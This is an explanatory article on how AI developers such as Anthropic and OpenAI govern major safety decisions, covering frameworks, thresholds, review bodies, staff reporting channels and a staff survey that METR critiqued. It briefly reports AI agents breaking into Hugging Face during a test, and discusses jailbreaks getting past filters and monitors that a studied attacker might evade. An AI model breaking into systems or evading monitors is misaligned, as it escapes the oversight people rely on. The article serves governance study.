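# How AI developers decide on a major safety change when researchers, external reviewers and regulators disagree

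## What a safety framework is and who judges it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have a safety framework, a written policy on which severe risks the company assesses, what protections it requires and who decides. Anthropic released its first in September 2023, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight later versions, ending with 3.4, effective July 2026. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is in its second version. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, a month after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

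Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and companies can change their own rules, but lawmakers have still borrowed from them. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI-governance institute, describe company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

The meaning of "severe" varies across these documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves the word for harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, sets a bar that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Anthropic has in mind harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A regulator may therefore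 have grounds to worry about a model that falls well short of what the developer's own framework counts as severe.

### Thresholds, safeguards and the risk that remains

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI requires protections for a High model before release, and for a Critical model while it is still in development.

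Those protections, called safeguards, lower the risk from a model through refusals, monitoring, access limits and security. OpenAI used an access limit in November 2026 when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. It rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, gave it only to a small group of vetted customers.

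Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous laboratory question in testing until one tester, after days of trying, finds a phrasing that gets an answer. The residual risk is the chance that a real attacker also finds such a phrasing and uses the answer to do harm. OpenAI commits not to release a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. The company judges what is acceptable by weighing the scale and probability of the harm against the strength of the safeguards, and it leaves a safety margin.

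Marginal risk is the risk one developer's model adds, given the models that others have already released. A company can concede that its model is dangerous and still argue that the marginal risk is small, because a rival's model already offers the same help.

Developers publish their reasoning in two main forms. One is the system card, which comes out with a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. For example, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It also disclosed that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it liked (Anthropic, 2026, policy version history).

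A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of the overall risk of its models and its justification for its decisions. Anthropic must also explain in the report whether the benefits justify the risks. The report appears every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model, and covers every public model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier models did. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the part on misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers did not intend) is an argument in eight claims. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's precautions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it already knows about. A reader who rejects one claim can see which conclusions depend on it. Engineers call this a safety case, meaning a structured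 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Who judges and who decides

Company researchers, external reviewers and regulators may disagree about a safety change. The company's researchers test the models, build many of the safeguards and draft the reports. They know the system best, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

External reviewers are outside people or organisations, including paid consultants, that a developer asks to assess its models or safety decisions. One is METR, a non-profit that measures dangerous abilities in AI models. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. In return, Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published, and METR could disclose whether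 Anthropic had done so.

Regulators are the public authorities that apply the law, such as California's Attorney General. Their reach varies by jurisdiction, and the US Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Inside the company, executives make the decision and answer to the board of directors. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee that recommends safeguards and release decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the framework, share the final decision on risk assessments. They then report to the board and to the Long-Term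 Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent trust that Anthropic must consult on some safety decisions and whose approval it needs for others.

### Four kinds of proposal

People who argue about "a safety change" may be arguing about quite different things.

A proposal to amend the framework's text would change the rule for every later model. In July 2026 Anthropic changed who sees its complete, unredacted Risk Reports. Until then all staff with regular clearance had received them; Anthropic now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic said that some material is sensitive enough to need tighter limits on access as the company grows. However, fewer colleagues may now be able to check the full argument. Both points matter in judging the rule, however capable any particular model is.

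Whether a model has reached a threshold is a question of fact, usually judged on incomplete evidence, and answering it does not change the framework's text. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

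A framework needs a rule for the weeks when it is uncertain whether a model has reached a threshold. Under a precautionary default, the stricter protections apply during that time. OpenAI reports having treated models this way "out of an abundance of caution", but that statement doesn't commit it to doing so every time.

Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is also separate from judging how dangerous it is. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

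A third question is whether to go ahead with training or release, which involves weighing residual risk and benefits. People can agree that a model has passed a threshold and still disagree about whether its safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber available to customers under restrictions even though it had the highest rating in the company's scheme. The decision can also come well before release. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls to match.

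The fourth kind is interpreting an unclear clause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy tied a threshold to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. These tests differ because twice the research effort need not bring twice the progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, in April 2026. Three months later it had to revise the threshold again, to settle whether a model would count as crossing it if overall progress were steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

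Whether a proposal is called an interpretation or an amendment can determine who decides on it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means, but an amendment needs the board's approval, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Calling an amendment an interpretation therefore skips that step. In a mild case before October 2024, Anthropic replaced the test tasks that its policy specified for measuring a model's autonomy but did not change the policy. It later acknowledged that the old wording could be read as requiring a policy update too. It considered the new test stronger, and it rewrote the clause to remove the ambiguity.

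### Four kinds of authority

The weight of a group's opinion depends on the group's powers. Advice is a view that the decision-maker may set aside. OpenAI's SAG has an advisory role and, under OpenAI's rules, cannot "filibuster", so leadership may decide without it. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic was also advice, though public advice is harder for a company to ignore.

Approving a proposal means giving consent that it needs to proceed. Anthropic's board must approve amendments, and the LTBT must approve the choice of external reviewers.

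A veto is the power to stop or undo something that would otherwise go ahead. OpenAI's board has one, since it may reverse a decision by the company's leadership. Unlike a change that needs approval, one subject to a veto takes effect if nobody acts. Governments can also have veto power. CNA reported that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

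The last kind is the power to punish afterwards. According to the website TensorFeed, California's law sets penalties for developers of up to $1 million per violation, which the Attorney General enforces. Such a fine influences the original decision only to the extent that executives expect it and mind paying it.

The same body can have different powers over different decisions. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only advises on amendments to the company's safety framework, but when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the basis of marginal risk, both the trust and the board must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

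### An invented example

In this invented case, a frontier developer runs a fixed filter in front of its model that blocks any request touching a list of laboratory topics, whoever asks. The company installed it early, in case a model became able to guide a person with basic training through making a known biological agent. It also blocks thousands of harmless questions from students and doctors. The company wants to replace it with a monitor, a second AI model that reads whole conversations and stops only those that look dangerous.

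The developer's framework allows the replacement only if the model still cannot do the dangerous task and the monitor works as well as the filter.

The research team approves. The model never completed the task in the team's trials. The team also tried 1,000 times to trick each safeguard, and got past the filter 12 times and the monitor 11 times.

The external reviewers accept that the model cannot do the task, but they object to the comparison because the team wrote its attacks with filters in mind. They argue that someone who studied how the monitor judges a conversation might beat it repeatedly.

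The regulator is satisfied with the comparison but has doubts about the model, because the team tested it for only one week and without the specialist software that an outsider could connect to it. Real developers recognise this worry. OpenAI, for example, treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

| Group | Model cannot yet do the task | Monitor works as well as the filter | View of the replacement |
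|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Accepts | Accepts | Approves |
| External reviewers | Accept | Reject | Object |
| Regulator | Doubts | Accepts | Has doubts |

The condition about the monitor resembles a promise Anthropic has made for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep "equally or more robust measures over time" but allows the specifics to change. "Equally robust" could mean that the measures let through no more attacks on average, or that they hold up no worse against the most skilled attacker. The research team uses one of these meanings and the external reviewers use the other.

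A developer can reduce disagreement by choosing its standard of judgment beforehand. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It would judge this by whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". In October, Anthropic said in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met the goal, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Someone at Anthropic still had to judge what "substantial" meant.

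The invented case includes all four kinds of proposal. If the framework names the filter, replacing it means amending the text. Whether the model can do the task is a threshold judgement, "as well as" needs interpreting, and someone must finally approve running the model behind the monitor. The chief executive makes that decision, and the directors can reverse it. Two of the three groups support each condition, but only one supports the replacement.

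## How a proposal passes through a company's own review

In the invented case, the groups still disagreed about the monitor when the dispute reached the chief executive. A real proposal reaches the chief executive by a different route at each company, because different events start the review. At OpenAI, a planned release starts it. Anthropic's Risk Reports follow their own schedule, so the company sometimes writes its full account of a decision after acting on it.

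### OpenAI's review of a release

OpenAI still appears to use the procedure in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, released in May 2026, describes the older document as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, but it was not among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on the company's *Safety* page.

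OpenAI reviews any release that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an earlier report already addresses the risks. This includes every frontier model it plans to release to the public, and AI agents that are much more capable than earlier ones, even if only staff use them. A change to an existing model can also count, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides, which is one of the few matters on which it has the final say.

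OpenAI begins its review with automated tests of the model's abilities, using scores set in advance to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version that almost never refuses, on the strongest settings and with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Staff submit the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The committee can then determine that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, determine that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

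The committee weighs the marks alongside other evidence, including how sound the tests were. A finding can still come quickly. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after reaching them, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. It must also state any notable limits of this information. The SAG reads it alongside the Capabilities Report and considers marginal risk by looking at what rival companies have already released.

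The committee again has three options:

- It can be confident that the safeguards are sufficient and recommend release.
- It can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work.
- It can find them insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions for the release.

The list does not include a recommendation never to release the model, although a finding that the safeguards are insufficient amounts to a recommendation not to release it yet. OpenAI also asks the committee to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

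These recommendations all go to the chief executive or a designee, whom the framework calls OpenAI Leadership. That person makes the decision and accepts any residual risk. The rule against a "filibuster" matters most when the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) asks for more evidence, such as another month of tests, because the group cannot make the company wait for the results.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair makes final decisions as needed, so a divided committee can still deliver a single recommendation. OpenAI commits to documenting the committee's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, but the framework does not require a record of minority views.

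This design is defensible because it makes one person answerable for the outcome and stops an expert committee from holding up a release indefinitely over a remote risk. Its weakness is that the person who may want the release chooses the people who assess it. At the end of the year, leadership can remove a member who objects often without giving a reason.

The chief executive answers to the board. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can see the process, review decisions and demand reports. The full board can reverse decisions, but some are harder to undo than others. It can quickly restore an access limit, but it cannot recall a model once outsiders have downloaded the weights.

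The power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) grew in October 2025, when the company restructured its business. As a condition of not opposing the restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms that let the SSC halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The SSC is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

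### Extending the review to training

OpenAI's 2025 framework focuses on the period just before release. It covers a model still in development only if the company's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. The company then chooses when during development to assess it. When an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no monitoring was running on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. Because the framework's protection during development depends on accurate forecasts, a similar underestimate could also keep a model out of the review.

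OpenAI first responded with monitoring. It now runs classifiers, small programs that look for signs of concerning activity, on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. According to Constantin, this raises computing costs by about 20%. OpenAI requires the monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for any model at least as capable as its Sol model.

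In September, OpenAI went further and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls this an aspiration and concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

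OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the three stages the company had in place by November, with a safety review between them. A model starts in research, where it runs in sandboxes (closed computing environments). It then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access.

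This description gives the committees a looser role than the 2025 framework does. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whereas the 2025 framework requires the SAG to review every covered deployment. The two are consistent if "may" refers only to the stages before release, which the 2025 framework covers only sometimes. If it also refers to releases, OpenAI has made a required step optional. The new framework will have to specify which OpenAI means.

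The review also had no detailed standard for Critical models. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, and its example safeguards covered only High models. Version 2 of the framework was still in place when OpenAI designated Astra Critical, so the company had to work out the standard while handling the first model that needed it.

### The break-up of the Preparedness team

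OpenAI's framework does not name the staff who write the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, so the company can reorganise those staff without amending the framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relied on reporting by the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had been responsible for assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain those risks. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to a narrower job on the implications of AI that improves itself.

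One critic was Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's "superalignment" safety team until he quit in 2024. He told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety group OpenAI had dismantled, after superalignment and AGI readiness, and objected that no single team now had a full overview. OpenAI, which was preparing to list its shares at the time, described the change as streamlining.

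On 18 August OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web published the denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment first, though the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Both accounts describe much the same arrangement, with a separate leader for each subject, but they disagree on whether that still counts as a team. The denial partly addresses the complaint that no one sees the whole picture, since Jain can see all of the leaders' work.

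Under the framework, the SAG determines whether a model has reached a critical threshold, and leadership makes the final decision. The reorganisation changed neither role. The Next Web also argued that a named team used to own the threshold decision, which overstates that team's formal role. But the reorganisation could affect the quality of the evidence the SAG receives, because a biologist on a team that is trying to ship a model may find it harder to report that the model is dangerous. It could also help, as The Next Web acknowledged, since a specialist who sits beside the engineers can get something fixed, whereas a central team's warnings can be filed without anyone acting on them.

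The one early test is mildly reassuring. In early August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of a cybersecurity finding. But this is a single case, and OpenAI had not disclosed who made the decision. The head of safety, with whom the SAG oversees the framework, also changed in the same period, when Johannes Heidecke left in July.

### Anthropic's review of a Risk Report

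At Anthropic, subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. For each threat, they estimate the residual risk and discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic next asks the drafters' colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and it usually asks trusted outsiders as well. The drafters may revise the report in response, but the decision-makers receive the comments along with it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) later receive the internal comments too, so an objection that the drafters rejected can still reach people outside management. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule.

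Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then make the final decision together. If both must agree, either can stop a plan. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them, and it does not state who appoints the RSO or can remove them. An RSO whose job depended on the chief executive would find it hard to block a plan the chief executive supported.

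Besides interpreting the policy, the RSO proposes changes to it, approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the policy has enough resources and receives staff reports of possible breaches. These combined duties give one person a full view of the system, but an RSO who misreads a rule may later judge whether the company followed it. As a partial check, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, though the review does not cover whether its decisions were right.

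Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the outcome only afterwards, and a model may already be in use by the time a Risk Report covers it. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a model that only staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks are significantly greater.

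In its next Risk Report, the company then has to discuss whether the internal deployments made in the meantime still appear reasonable. By then, staff may have been using the model for months. The LTBT can ask questions before the report comes out, because it gets regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards.

### When a company argues from marginal risk

Anthropic must involve its board and the LTBT before going ahead if it determines that AI systems such as its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own marginal risk is small. In that case, the Risk Report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and press for regulation.

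The board and the LTBT have to approve the report only if the argument plays a "major role" in the decision. An argument can therefore need the extra analysis without needing their approval. The policy does not say who decides whether an argument plays a major role, but the RSO makes judgement calls on interpretation. The RSO also approves the report with the chief executive when the board and the LTBT don't have to.

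OpenAI addresses the same argument by setting conditions that the change must meet. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The decision follows the ordinary process, so the chief executive can make it without anyone else's prior approval.

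Each company has a protection that the other lacks. OpenAI may not lower its safeguards to its rival's level, whoever approves the change. At Anthropic, two bodies outside management have to agree, but the policy does not require its safeguards to stay ahead of a competitor's in that situation. Anthropic does promise to delay development or release as needed if it is clearly ahead with a model that crosses its threshold for automated research and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

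### Changing the rules themselves

The companies differ most in how they amend their safety policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board must approve them. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record how it differs from the previous one.

At OpenAI, the SAG reviews a proposed change to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the same process as a release. The chief executive can therefore approve an exception to a rule or remove the rule itself, and the board can reverse either decision afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's consent to adopt a new rule, but usually not to approve a release under the existing rules.

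OpenAI has a more formal process for amending its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to meet its legal duties. Proposals can come from the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership, the general counsel and the heads of safety systems, preparedness, information security and compliance. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update, by which time the new text may already apply.

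### Which steps can stop a proposal

In the invented case, OpenAI would probably need a new Safeguards Report to replace the filter with the monitor, because the old report would have relied on the filter. The SAG could act on the external reviewers' objection by asking for tests with attackers who had studied the monitor. The chief executive could have the tests run or make the change without them, and the board could later order the company to restore the filter.

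Anthropic has promised to keep its classifier guards, AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, at least as robust as its first set. It may change its practices above that minimum if it reports noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The RSO could refuse the replacement if they judged the monitor weaker. If the RSO accepted it, the monitor might run for months before the board read a written justification.

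In both companies, most steps only inform the person who decides. Reports, staff comments and outside opinions can change that person's mind, and they leave a record that makes a reckless decision harder to defend. The same applies to the embedded assessors described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, who work inside OpenAI with access to its internal systems and publish reports. Advice may still have considerable influence, since a chief executive who hears a firm warning from the SAG may well choose to wait. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but the public record does not show whether the SAG gave such a warning first.

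The table covers the main routes. "Not named" means that the company's framework does not assign the role.

| Proposal | Who proposes or drafts | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can block or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release of a covered model | Not named | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board can reverse; SSC can halt the release |
| OpenAI: change to the Preparedness Framework | Not named | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board can reverse |
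| OpenAI: change to the Frontier Governance Framework | SAG, executive leadership or one of five named officers | Legal department; SSC and OpenAI Ireland's board oversee material changes | Not named | Not named |
| Anthropic: Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Subject experts | Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | Not named; board and LTBT receive notice |
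| Anthropic: Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Subject experts | Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders | Chief executive and RSO, with the approval of the board and the LTBT | Board or LTBT, by withholding approval |
| Anthropic: change to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and RSO | LTBT, which the board consults | Board | Board, by withholding approval |

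## How companies collect and answer disagreement among their own staff

Suppose, in the invented case, that one member of the research team thinks the monitor is weaker than the filter. The team has already approved the replacement, so the chief executive will hear of this doubt only if the researcher can raise it above the team. OpenAI tells its staff that ordinary discussion is often the best place to start, because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also have formal channels for objections that discussion has not settled.

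### Reporting a breach and reporting a bad decision

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety framework anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and protect the reporter from retaliation. Every quarter it updates the board on the reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

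When a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Under the rules Anthropic published in December 2025, such a report went to the company's president, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules. The newer requirement is stricter as written, but the director may be a member of management.

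The researcher who doubts the monitor can use this channel only if the replacement would break the framework. A monitor less robust than Anthropic's first classifier guards would break it. If the researcher thinks the monitor meets the standard but is still a bad idea, that objection belongs in the internal comments on the next Risk Report.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to challenge bad decisions as well as breaches of rules. OpenAI defines a safety concern as any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society, and gives weak safeguards as an example. The AI safety entry in the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was narrower and listed only violations of law, regulation or company policy.

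A researcher at OpenAI can take the concern to the Compliance team or its anonymous Integrity Line. Compliance consults subject experts. It may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. Compliance asks whether the right decision-makers have enough information, so it could close its review without settling whether the monitor is weaker than the filter.

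OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more formally than reports of safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator who collects documents and interviews people, and normally gives an update within 30 days. An intentional violation of its safety policies counts as misconduct, but OpenAI also lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern, so an accidental breach of the framework might get only the informal review. In the framework, OpenAI promises to "track and appropriately investigate" possible breaches, which could mean either procedure.

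Anthropic's directors hear about alleged breaches whether or not the company confirms them, but staff can't use the channel to contest a judgement call. OpenAI's staff can contest judgement calls, but Compliance decides whether a director hears about their objections.

### What staff can see, and whether the channels work

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive its unredacted Risk Reports and can compare them with the public version. If one of them thinks the redactions hide something an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust agrees, the report counts as "significantly redacted". Anthropic must then obtain a full external review if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

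OpenAI's employees may request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on the model's abilities and safeguards, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information. Employees can learn the group's conclusions from a summary, but they will usually need the test itself to find a flaw in it.

There is little public evidence on how well these channels work. According to AIWI, by December 2025 no AI company had published figures on how often staff used its channel and what happened afterwards. Useful figures would include the share of reporters who suffer retaliation and the share who stay anonymous, which indicates how much staff trust the process. The policies were not always public either. In November 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was public, while Anthropic said its policy was private (*Indicator Whistleblowing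 policies*, 2025). Anthropic published its policy the following month.

AIWI also warns that people who report internally risk retaliation. It cites US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their company. That figure probably overstates the risk, because about 75% of the insiders behind successful SEC cases in 2021 had also reported internally first, and an employer can hardly retaliate against a reporter it doesn't know about. The figures also come from securities enforcement, so they may not apply to AI companies.

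A promise not to retaliate can also be hard to enforce. AIWI points out that an internal policy does not normally create legal rights, because standard American employment contracts let a company dismiss staff at will. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as isolating someone who raised a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A dismissed researcher and a manager could easily disagree about whether the dismissal was retaliation or performance management. Whistleblower laws give some staff separate protection.

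### Asking staff whether a model has crossed a threshold

Companies can also ask staff for their opinions instead of waiting for objections. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a staff survey among its tests of autonomous ability, and Anthropic ran another for Claude Opus 4.5. By Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the survey had become the main evidence on one threshold, because the model scored so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show it was below that threshold.

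The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4") within three months, assuming modest improvements to the tools around the model. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

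Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic then messaged the five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

This was not quite accurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but that is Anthropic's interpretation. METR more carefully said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

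METR rated this misstatement a significant issue, and it gave the range of possible answers the same rating. The lowest option, "below 50%", covers everything from a negligible chance to one just under 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result, even though few people would find a 40% chance reassuring.

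METR also objected to the follow-up, because employees may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Checking that people understood the question was sensible, but Anthropic checked only with those whose answers implied more risk, so it could catch only misreadings that overstated the risk. Some of the other 11 might also have had a different threshold in mind.

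The wording may have pushed answers the same way. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safety level at stake, and told staff at the start that it was a main input on ruling that level "out or in". The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated both the wording and the small number of respondents as minor problems.

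METR's last doubt was whether anyone can answer such questions well. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them by 19%. Anthropic's staff estimated the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 at anywhere from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, according to The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), which quotes the system card. If they overrated the model, as the developers in METR's trial overrated their tools, their verdict that it fell short would be more reassuring. METR did not rely on that possibility, and one trial of older tools is weak evidence for it.

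METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR based this on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic did not have those months of use when it released the model, and METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone.

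Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case on the risks of misalignment, and how the company had reduced them, if a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published a report on sabotage risks anyway so that it would not rely solely on that judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the release in *Claude Opus 4.6*, but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

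For later surveys, METR recommended a larger group, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe how long each respondent had used the model, and with what access. However, better answers to the same question would no longer be enough, because a model now crosses Anthropic's threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is the ability to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which a model that can't replace a junior researcher doesn't have. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which could happen while every researcher keeps their job, for example if people chose the research directions and AI did everything else.

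### When testers had doubts and the data looked good

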